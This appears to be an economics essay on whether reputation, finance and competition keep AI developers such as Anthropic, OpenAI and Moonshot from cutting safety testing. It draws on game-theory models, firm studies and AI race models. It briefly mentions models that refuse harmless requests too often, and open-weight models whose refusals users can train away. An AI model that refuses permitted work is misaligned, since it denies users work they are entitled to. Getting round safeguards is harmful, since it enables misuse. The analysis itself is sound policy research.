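| 30% | 17 | Not even 100% | 20 (just under) | Not even 100% |

A 5% yearly chance that the dealings end roughly cancels out 5% yearly growth. Investors who demand 30% a year from a start-up do so partly because many start-ups fail, so adding a separate chance of failure to that rate would count the same risk twice.

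Impatience does more damage when outsiders take longer to discover neglect. Suppose they always discover it, but only after three years. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would save 54 by neglecting safety over those three years but lose later premiums worth 73, so it would keep its promise. With a discount factor of 0.72, it would save 45 and lose only 13, so it would break its promise.

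### Patience in the laboratory

Experimenters can control patience by letting chance decide whether a game continues. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more in any one round by cheating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. If each round has a 75% chance of leading to another with the same partner, players should behave as if their discount factor were 0.75.

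Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled results from many such experiments, with more than 2,000 participants. People cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, participants cooperated roughly a tenth of the time when there was no next round, just over a quarter of the time when the chance of another round was 50%, and more than a third of the time when it was 75%.

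The survey also found that cooperation often fails even when players are patient enough to sustain it in theory. Cooperation became common mainly in games where it was worthwhile even for a player who thought their partner only 50% likely to cooperate. The earlier example of two AI developers, each deciding whether to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, shows why. The less patient the developers are, the more confident each must be that the other will follow if it holds back first. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding back first is worthwhile if the rival is at least 22% likely to follow. That threshold rises to 50% at a discount factor of 0.8 and 78% at 0.72.

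After every round, players in these experiments saw what their partner had done. If they often failed to cooperate even with that information, developers whose safety work is hidden will probably find cooperation harder.

### Firms that need cash now

A firm that urgently needs cash can behave impatiently even if its owners are willing to wait. Maksimovic and Titman's *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (1991) showed how debt can weaken a firm's incentive to maintain product quality.

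Suppose the developer in the base case owes lenders a payment this year and will be 15 short if it tests carefully. If it misses the payment, the lenders take over and the owners lose future premiums worth 90. If it skips the testing, it saves 20 and can pay. Even if outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, the owners keep 45 on average. The owners therefore cheat to protect the same premiums that normally keep the developer honest. A new lender would usually cover a shortfall of 15 to rescue a business worth 90, but it may refuse if earlier lenders have first claim on the profits or if it can't tell a sound business from a failing one.

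Studies of several industries fit this account. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that among 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, found that supermarket companies ran out of products more often after taking on heavy debt, using government price collectors' records of products missing from shelves. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and their recalls tended to be more serious.

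None of these researchers could assign debt or losses to firms at random. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, and companies that borrow heavily may differ from others in ways besides their debt. Matsa's evidence is stronger because it follows companies as their debt rises. It also concerns empty shelves, which shoppers notice at once. If heavy debt leads firms to neglect quality that customers can see, it should be at least as dangerous for quality they can't see.

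### What the developers earn and owe

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in the autumn of 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

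The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of Anthropic's convertible notes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With that much money available, Anthropic doesn't need to cut its testing to pay its immediate bills.

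Anthropic's future bills are more worrying. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades. Of this, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while Anthropic's customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Anthropic also warns that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others and force it to repay debt early (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

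If Anthropic's sales fell, these commitments would put it under the same pressure as a heavily indebted supermarket company. For now, sales are growing so fast that the danger is remote. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. But the events that would create this pressure, such as a fall in demand, would also reduce the value of future trust.

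OpenAI has less room for a setback than Anthropic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic made a profit of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on its own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges. The two companies may not adjust their figures in the same way, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

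A company that relies on investors to cover its losses can still be patient, because investors will fund losses today if they expect large enough profits later. But they can withdraw quickly, so a developer that has to raise money again next year has a strong reason to show them a new model before then.

### Does a huge valuation mean a huge stake?

Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). If investors required the base case's 11% return and profits never grew, Anthropic would have to earn about $194 billion a year forever to be worth that much. That is nearly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue, before subtracting any costs. Investors must therefore be counting on profits many years away, so the owners have a lot to lose if something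 destroys the company's future.

The reputational stake includes only the part of that future that depends on trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to them. But a business may value a model that follows instructions and protects its files without caring how thoroughly the developer tested for rare disasters. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to reduce some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about frequent refusals. Removing unnecessary refusals need not make a model less safe, but the complaints show that precautions can lose a developer business as well as win it.

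If a tenth of Anthropic's value depended on trust in its safety work, the company would have $175 billion at stake. If neglecting some of that work saved $2 billion a year, even a 1.2% chance of discovery would deter the company from doing so. By this estimate, the valuation protects the public very well against ordinary cost-cutting.

The valuation also makes delay more expensive. If a delay convinced investors that Anthropic was falling behind and its value fell by 5%, the owners would lose $87.5 billion. They would then prefer the delay only if they thought that skipping the safety work was at least 50% likely to be discovered. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

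*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post on Anthropic's safety policy, points out that the company loosened the policy step by step as its valuation rose. It dropped its promise to pause in the month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The timing can't show that money caused the change, since Anthropic gave other reasons. But the rising valuation evidently did not stop the company from withdrawing an expensive promise.

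A stake that rests on distant profits also shrinks more when the cost of capital rises. If that cost rises by two percentage points, to about 13%, the stake in the base case falls by 15%, from 90 to 76. If the premium grows by 5% a year, the stake falls by a quarter, from 172 to about 129. An ordinary change in investors' mood could therefore weaken a developer's incentives without any change in its business. Investors may even value a developer less for being careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some might discount Anthropic's shares because its legal form requires it to consider the public benefit.

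### If the world may change in a few years

People at AI companies often expect AI to transform the economy soon. In the November version of its prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

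Such expectations could make even a rich company impatient. A 20% yearly chance of an ending means that the present business lasts about five years on average. If managers thought it would last only two, the yearly chance would be 50%, the discount factor 0.45 and the stake about 8. Certain discovery would then not deter a temptation of 20. (A fixed end date that everybody foresaw would be worse still.)

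However, today's reputation might still be valuable in a transformed economy. Governments and companies may prefer to give more powerful systems to a developer that was careful with weaker ones. The relationship would then continue, and the premium might grow enormously. Suppose it rises by 50% a year for three years and then stays level. At a discount factor of 0.9, the stake is about 278. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the relationship will end, the stake is 67, still more than twice what it would be with the same risk but no growth. A forecast of rapid progress can therefore make a developer more or less careful, depending on whether its managers think trust will still matter afterwards.

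Outsiders can judge a developer's patience by what it gives up while its prospects are good, since they can't observe what its managers think. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, the month it went public, so its shareholders had not prevented it from waiting.

### Whose patience counts

The people who control a company may value its future differently from the investors who own most of it. General Motors lost its suppliers' trust after heavy losses led its board to replace the chief executive. Anthropic's public shareholders could hardly force out its chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that these shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote between them. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the other 50.1% through a single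 share that pays no profits.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of its directors. This power has no expiry date. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

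Trustees who gain nothing from this year's profits should find it easier to accept a costly delay. But they choose directors and do not run the tests, so they may know little about hidden safety effort unless managers tell them. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers it a good governance body, but not one built for AI safety. In October it had one empty seat and four members: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist.

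Much of the prospectus treats harm as a business risk to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's statement that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or avoid buying. The company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else, and proposes a second document for the public. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so these warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would spend to prevent the harm.

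The founders have more influence over that decision than anyone else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, so they personally have less to gain from neglecting safety, but also less to lose if the company's reputation suffers. Even founders who care little about this year's profit may hurry if they believe, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause, that waiting would let less careful companies set the pace.

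## Does the entry of new competitors break the promise?

Less careful companies can also take customers from a careful developer or force it to cut its prices, which leaves it with less to lose by breaking its promise. In the base case, the developer earns a trust premium of 10 a year. If new competitors halve the premium, the reputational stake falls from 90 to 45. Neglect still saves 20, so deterring it now requires at least a 44% chance that outsiders will expose it, up from 22%. If the premium fell below about 2.2, the developer would neglect safety even if exposure were certain.

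This calculation assumes that customers punish neglect as they did before. But new competitors also give customers more alternatives, which could make the punishment harsher.

### How rivals compete away the premium

Klein and Leffler thought customers would protect the premium by distrusting low prices. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that customers often have no good reason for this distrust. Whatever price it charges today, a firm that cheats saves the difference in cost between the good product and the bad one but loses its future premiums. So a firm that offers a bargain this year but expects to charge full price later still has a reason to be honest, and sensible customers should accept the bargain.

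Suppose the developer in the base case gives up its whole premium for one year and permanently gains 20% more customers. This costs it 10 this year but earns it an extra 2 a year from next year, which is worth 18 today, so the move is profitable. Any permanent gain above about 11% would be profitable. But its rivals can do the same. If they all keep undercutting one another, no future premium remains to keep any of them honest now. Kranton proves that in such a market there is no equilibrium in which firms always produce high quality.

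The proof works only if a price cut wins enough customers who stay and doesn't make the firm's sales more erratic, because a firm with unusually many customers this year has more to gain than usual by cheating them. If the developer's new customers were likely to leave next year, they would be right to distrust the low price. Kranton's argument therefore seems to apply better to businesses that build a model into their own software and can't easily switch than to people who change chatbots from month to month.

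Firms could protect the premium by punishing any rival that undercuts them, which Kranton calls a collusive strategy. Medieval guilds openly restricted competition by limiting how many people could enter a trade and how long members could work. They also inspected goods. German guilds, for example, forbade pewtersmiths to use too much lead, a fault that customers would discover only after long use.

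Kranton found little modern evidence that competition for customers lowers quality. One study she cites found that advertising, which helps firms compete for customers, lowered the price and quality of optometrists' services. The guilds are weaker evidence, since their members profited from restricting competition whether or not the restrictions improved quality.

### How rivals can strengthen the threat

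Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) reaches the opposite conclusion. With no rivals, a firm that customers have come to trust completely can safely slack off. Competition changes this because customers can leave a firm they still think well of if they think another is slightly more likely to be good.

With the accident rates used earlier, one accident lowers customers' confidence in a trusted developer from 99% to 94%. If the developer has no rivals, its customers will probably stay. But if several rivals have had no accident and customers are still 99% sure of each, they have a reason to switch at once.

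In the equilibrium Hörner focuses on, customers leave a firm after a single bad result, so only firms with perfect records survive. New firms charge very little, and their prices rise as their records lengthen, until they earn a premium. Customers in Hörner's model, unlike those in Kranton's, are right to distrust a firm that cuts its price, because prices are already so low that a firm charging less would have no reason to work hard.

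Customers who leave this readily also ruin careful firms that have bad luck, and their readiness to leave doesn't make an accident better evidence of neglect. The earlier calculation assumed that customers leave permanently after one accident, and even then the developer resisted temptations only up to about 4.

Hörner also assumes that customers can switch firms at no cost and that one firm's failure doesn't lower their opinion of the others. But AI developers partly share a reputation, so after a serious accident customers might have no better developer to switch to.

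### Too few rivals or too many

*Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) shows how both arguments can be right. A firm's reason to be honest depends on the difference between what it earns when customers trust it and what it earns when they don't. If it has no close rivals, many customers will keep buying after it cheats, because a poor product is better than none. As rivals arrive, a distrusted firm loses these sales and the difference grows. With very many rivals, even a trusted firm earns almost nothing, so the difference shrinks.

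The base case could lie in the middle of this range, as in these illustrative figures:

| Rivals | Yearly profit if trusted | Yearly profit if distrusted | Trust premium | Stake | Discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 26 | 4 | 36 | 56% |
| A few | 20 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 22% |
| Many | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 44% |

In one of Bar-Isaac's examples, a firm keeps its quality high only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. The example assumes that the bad product is nearly as good as the good one, so these numbers are no guide to how many AI developers would be best. Bar-Isaac also finds that a firm can sometimes gain by helping a rival to enter, perhaps by licensing its specialist knowledge, because customers will then believe the firm's promise of quality. Kranton's model rules out any such benefit by assuming that a firm caught cheating never earns a profit again, however few rivals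 it has.

AI developers differ from Bar-Isaac's firm in what they save by cheating. That firm pays for quality on every unit it sells, so if it loses half its customers, it also saves only half as much by cheating. An AI developer tests a model once, however many people use it. If a competitor takes half its customers, the premium halves but the temptation stays at 20. Entry is therefore more dangerous to a promise of careful testing than to a promise of, say, careful technical support, which costs less when there are fewer customers. (In Tsoy's supply-chain model, competition increased spending on safety, but the competing firms paid for accidents themselves.)

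### An extra coffee mill in Rwanda

The best evidence on how competition affects unwritten promises comes from Rwanda, where farmers sell coffee cherries to local mills. For *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020) surveyed nearly all the mills operating in 2012 and about five farmers near each one. Mills often lend farmers money or give them fertiliser and other supplies before the harvest. Farmers often accept part of their payment months later, because they have no better way to save. Many mills also help with loans for unexpected expenses.

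No court enforces these promises. A farmer who has taken a mill's supplies can sell the cherries to another mill, and a mill can refuse to make the later payment it promised. Macchiavello and Morjaria combined managers' and farmers' answers about all these practices into one index of how much each mill relied on unwritten promises.

Macchiavello and Morjaria could not simply compare mills that had many rivals with mills that had few, because new mills may open where farmers are unusually skilled or the existing mill is badly run. They instead used an engineering model from the early 2000s that identified good sites for mills, for instance near a road and slightly downhill from a spring. Nobody had put the model into practice because the detailed maps it needed were not available. The researchers assembled the data and scored every square kilometre of the country as a mill site.

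Cherries spoil within hours, so mills compete mainly with others nearby. Macchiavello and Morjaria compared mills where the land within 5 kilometres was equally suitable for milling, but the land between 5 and 10 kilometres away varied in suitability. More suitable land in that outer ring attracted more rivals, but it should not otherwise have affected how a mill and its farmers treated each other. In a later survey, the ring's suitability was unrelated to farmers' wages, other sources of income or access to bank accounts, which supports this assumption.

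Each additional mill within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations. Loans before the harvest, late payments and help afterwards all became less common. Mills received fewer cherries at less predictable times, and their processing costs per kilo rose by about 7%. The coffee also had more defects that depend on farmers' care, such as pest damage.

An extra mill raised the price of coffee cherries by only about 1%, and farmers' revenue from coffee fell by about 8%, though the revenue estimate is fairly uncertain. Because farmers could not trust mills to pay them later, they processed more of their coffee at home and sold it when they needed cash, even though home-processed coffee fetched much less.

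An extra mill can weaken a promise by giving farmers another buyer or by taking business from the original mill. To separate the two effects, Macchiavello and Morjaria divided the area around each mill into quarters. An extra mill in a farmer's own quarter lowered the index by 0.34 standard deviations. An extra mill in another quarter, where the farmer was less likely to sell, lowered it by 0.22. About two thirds of the drop therefore seems to come from the original mill having less business to protect, although the estimate for the remaining third is imprecise.

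An AI developer could lose business in the same way. Even if a hospital refused to use a cheap new model, the developer's promise to the hospital would weaken if other customers left. If losing other business gives the developer a 10% chance of failing each year, its stake falls to 43, as before. If competition also halves the premium, the stake is only 21, and outsiders must have a 94% chance of exposing neglect.

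Macchiavello and Morjaria warn against concluding that farmers would be better off with a single mill. The average mill already had six rivals, and an extra one did less damage where a mill had fewer than four. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, so one more might do little harm to promises or even strengthen them. In their 2021 summary of the research, *The dangers of emerging-market competition*, they suggest that enforcing contracts better would help more than limiting entry.

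### Newcomers who face less scrutiny

In Shapiro's market, a newcomer had to sell good products at a loss until customers trusted it, which protected established firms. In AI, a newcomer may have an advantage because it attracts less attention. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company whose model must meet a strict safety standard to avoid damaging the company's reputation, and a new company that only has to meet a looser one.

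Each company in the model decides how much of its training data should teach performance and how much safety. Suppose the ideal answer to a question is 10 for performance and 0 for safety, and the error in performance is the square of the distance from 10. The established company devotes 70% of its data to performance, so even with unlimited data its AI would output 7, an error of 9. The newcomer devotes 90%, so with unlimited data its AI would output 9, an error of 1. The newcomer therefore performs better if its smaller dataset adds less than 8 to its error.

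The newcomer can catch up with finite data even if the established company has infinite data. If the established company's data is finite, the newcomer needs just as much at first, but its requirement then grows more slowly than the established company's data. In one range, with settings based on language models, if the established company increases its data 16-fold, the newcomer needs to increase its own only 8-fold to keep up. Beyond a certain point, the newcomer needs hardly any more.

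The newcomer's advantage depends on the difference between the two safety standards. With the same settings, halving the difference multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the standards are already closer together. A newcomer that attracts more scrutiny as it grows would therefore lose much of its advantage.

Jagadeesan and colleagues use linear regression, a simple statistical method, in place of a real language model. They also assume that safety and performance conflict, as when a cautious model refuses harmless requests. Much of the testing in the base case costs money and delays the release but would not make a model less useful. When safety and performance do conflict, a company that fears for its reputation restricts its model, and a less cautious company can then take the customers who made that reputation valuable.

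### Copying a rival's shortcut

Even before it takes any customers, a careless competitor may also affect how a developer behaves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this online with 338 people, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, players who chose safe development moved forward one step, while those who chose unsafe development moved one and a half steps and earned more right away.

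A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader received a prize of 100, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with how often the leader had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

The results supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

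Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For someone who had played safe in the previous round and was level with the rival, the odds were almost twice as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

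The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them. Every participant had exactly one rival, so the study can't show what happens when more companies enter. A follow-up by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran races with two to five AI agents. The effect of the number of competitors differed between AI models, and some models had trouble keeping track of the game.

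In the experiment, an unsafe choice reduced the rival's earnings and could deprive the rival of the prize, but only the player who made it risked a setback. Unlike the players, real developers have customers who might reward them for staying careful, but developers can also impose much of the risk on other people. If developers do tend to copy a rival's shortcuts, one careless newcomer could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's safety framework already allows the company to relax some requirements after a rival's careless release.

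### What open-weight developers have done

Some of the strongest new competitors publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of AI capability and first among open-weight models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a restrictive licence.

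British and American government institutes tested whether Kimi K3 would help with cyberattacks, and its safeguards did not stop it (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). It was still more capable than any earlier open-weight model the institutes had tested.

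Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because users can often retrain it to stop refusing requests but need data and skill to teach it something it never learned.

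Moonshot says the change made the model worse at hacking, and Constantin reports that the company claims the model still rivals the best American ones at coding. If so, the precaution probably did little to deter businesses that mainly want a model to write software.

Moonshot's decision to curb the hacking ability of its new Kimi model shows that a new competitor will not always take every available shortcut, though it isn't evidence that customers demanded the precaution. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks, and Moonshot may have been thinking of governments as much as buyers.

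When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, outsiders can spend as long as they like testing the exact model that people will use, so they depend less on Moonshot's own testing. But Moonshot can't recall the copies if a test later reveals a serious danger, and it loses no income when someone who runs a free copy stops trusting it. Reputation can still discipline Moonshot through customers who pay to use its models on Moonshot's computers, but not through everyone who uses the models.

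### Do buyers pay extra for safety?

A careful developer could survive this competition if enough buyers were willing to pay for its safety work. Prices alone can't show whether they are. Suppose a business pays 12 for a closed model when an open-weight model of similar ability costs 10. The business may be paying the extra 2 for careful testing, better technical support or a supplier in its own country. The extra 2 adds to the reputational stake only if the business would stop paying it after learning that the developer had neglected safety.

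Customers' reactions to the institutes' findings about Kimi K3 would be better evidence than Moonshot's prices. If buyers valued safeguards against misuse, some should have left Moonshot after the findings, while buyers of rival models with similar abilities stayed. A fall in Moonshot's sales alone would not show this, because other new models appearing at the same time could also have drawn customers away.

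Buyers have the clearest reason to pay for precautions that protect their own business, such as preventing leaks of their files. But even for this kind of protection, some of the most cautious buyers may prefer an open-weight model. An insurer can run one on its own computers without sending its files elsewhere, and can test a version that will not change unless the insurer changes it.

Safeguards against cyberattacks mostly protect strangers, so a new competitor that skips this work can charge less than a careful developer without giving its own customers a worse product.

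## What does a sudden jump in capability do?

A sudden jump in capability can change a developer's incentives within weeks, while new competitors usually take months or years to reduce its trust premium. The jump can raise the reward for cutting safety work and shorten the time that the developer still needs anyone's trust. It can also make the developer's good record a less reliable guide to its next model.

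### A prize larger than the reputation

Suppose the developer in the base case finds a method that makes its next model far more capable. If it cuts testing short, it can launch before any rival and gain 100, instead of saving the usual 20. Its reputational stake is still 90, so it would neglect safety even if customers were certain to find out.

The jump may also make trust more valuable, since customers have more to fear from a careless developer of powerful models. At a discount factor of 0.9, the stake is nine times the yearly premium:

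| Yearly premium after the jump | Stake | Discovery needed to deter a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Not even 100% |
| 11.1 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 | 180 | 56% |
| 50 | 450 | 22% |

A premium just above 11 is enough to sustain the promise only if a breach is certain to be discovered. For the promise to be as secure as it was before the jump, the premium would have to rise fivefold, as the temptation did.

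In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found the same problem in cartels. Suppose three firms each earn 10 in an ordinary year by keeping prices high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 30, a gain of 20. It doesn't cheat if doing so would lose it future profits worth 30. In a boom that doubles profits, undercutting would gain it 40, but it would still lose only 30 in future profits. The firms therefore agree on a lower price at which each earns 15, so that cheating gains no more than 30.

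An AI developer could also promise less testing when the temptation to neglect it is high. If the gain from neglect is proportional to the testing promised, and customers keep paying the full premium, the developer would need to cut its promise by only a tenth. But it would then do less testing on the model that probably needs it most.

The punishment stays fixed in Rotemberg and Saloner's model because they assume that demand next year doesn't depend on demand this year. A jump in AI capability is more likely to last, so it will also change the future value of trust. The evidence from cartels is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that cement prices tend to fall in good times, but *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices in high-margin industries moved more against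 the business cycle, as the model predicts.

A shock can also break a promise by making the relationship less valuable. The economists Garey Ramey and Joel Watson showed in 1997 that firms and workers may part after a bad shock even though they would jointly gain by staying together. The same can happen in the earlier example of a developer and one large customer, whose joint gain of 10 a year makes the future of their relationship worth 90. If a free model can suddenly do most of the work, the joint gain might fall to 2 and the future's value to 18. This is less than the 20 that the developer saves by neglecting safety, so no bonus can keep both sides honest, and they lose the remaining 2 a year as well.

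### When the price of coffee jumped

Coffee exporters face this kind of temptation whenever the market price jumps between signing a contract and delivering the coffee. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello, 2019) studies 967 loans that one lender made to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, a mill agrees to sell coffee to a foreign buyer, and the lender advances money based on that agreement so the mill can buy coffee from farmers. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender. These contracts are in writing, but courts and arbitrators typically don't enforce them.

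Some contracts fix the price in advance, while others follow the world price at delivery. Only a fixed price gives the mill a reason to sell to someone else after the world price jumps. Blouin and Macchiavello measured how unexpected each jump was by comparing the market price at delivery with the futures price for that date when the contract was signed. When the price turned out 10% higher than expected, defaults rose by almost 3 percentage points on fixed-price contracts but did not rise on the others.

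Some mills might have defaulted because they ran out of money, not by choice, since a higher world price may also raise what they have to pay farmers. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at sudden price rises after the harvest, when the mills' accounts showed that they had already paid the farmers. A rise at that stage could only make a mill richer. Yet mills with a fixed-price delivery due in the week after a rise were about 12 percentage points more likely to default than those with one due in the week before.

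They estimate that between 42% and 59% of the defaults on fixed-price contracts were deliberate. The lender's records don't show whether the coffee arrived, so they inferred defaults from loans that mills repaid very late or not at all. They got similar results using other signs of a broken contract.

Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the lender, especially if they had defaulted after an unexpected price rise. But almost all were still in business years later. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that for the median contract, the mill's relationships with the buyer and the lender were worth 44% of the contract's value. Roughly speaking, a mill that could still repay its loan would gain by breaking such a contract only if the price rose by more than that.

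Buyers and mills with less valuable relationships tended to use contracts whose price follows the market. These contracts remove the temptation but leave the mill exposed if the price falls. An AI customer can't similarly pay a developer whatever the developer could have gained by launching first.

### A race that happens only once

The first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, whereas a coffee mill that breaks a contract can gain only one good sale. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build such an AI. Bova, Müller and Harack set out and extend their model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

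Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (disaster is certain) to 1 (disaster is impossible). Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the fastest team wins and gets 1, and the losers get 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win, and when e is 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

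Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of collecting the prize. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in front, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 87.5%. A sudden jump can therefore make the race safer if it puts one team far ahead, or more dangerous if it lets the others catch up.

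More teams also make the race more dangerous, because the leader's advantage is then usually smaller. If the teams' capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and μ is less than e, the average chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.8, this is 79% for two teams and 90% for five.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The teams race only once, so they have no future customers to lose and no reputation to protect. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), note that the model also leaves out how teams might change their strategies during the race. Real developers have released one AI system after another, and no release has yet ended the contest. The race model is mainly a warning about how developers might behave if they believed the next release would end it.

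Bova and colleagues propose that all teams promise beforehand to give away part of the prize. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, losing would be half as bad. In the example, the leader would then raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But the winner would have to keep this promise after winning, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

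### When the developer no longer needs anyone

A promise can fail long before the developer becomes that powerful. Suppose everyone knows the last year in which it will need customers. If customers kept paying the premium until then, the developer in the base case would be honest as long as at least three more years of premiums were to come, because three years of premiums are worth 24.4, more than the saving of 20. With only two more years, worth 17.1, it would take the saving.

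But customers can do the same calculation, so they stop paying premiums earlier. As Klein and Leffler argued, this reasoning repeats back to the present, so the promise isn't credible even now. An uncertain date weakens the promise less, because it works like a yearly chance that the relationship will end.

The same applies to a developer that expects to need no staff. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. By their definition, a company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast may be wrong, but a developer that expects it to come true already has less reason to worry about what its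 researchers will think of it in two years.

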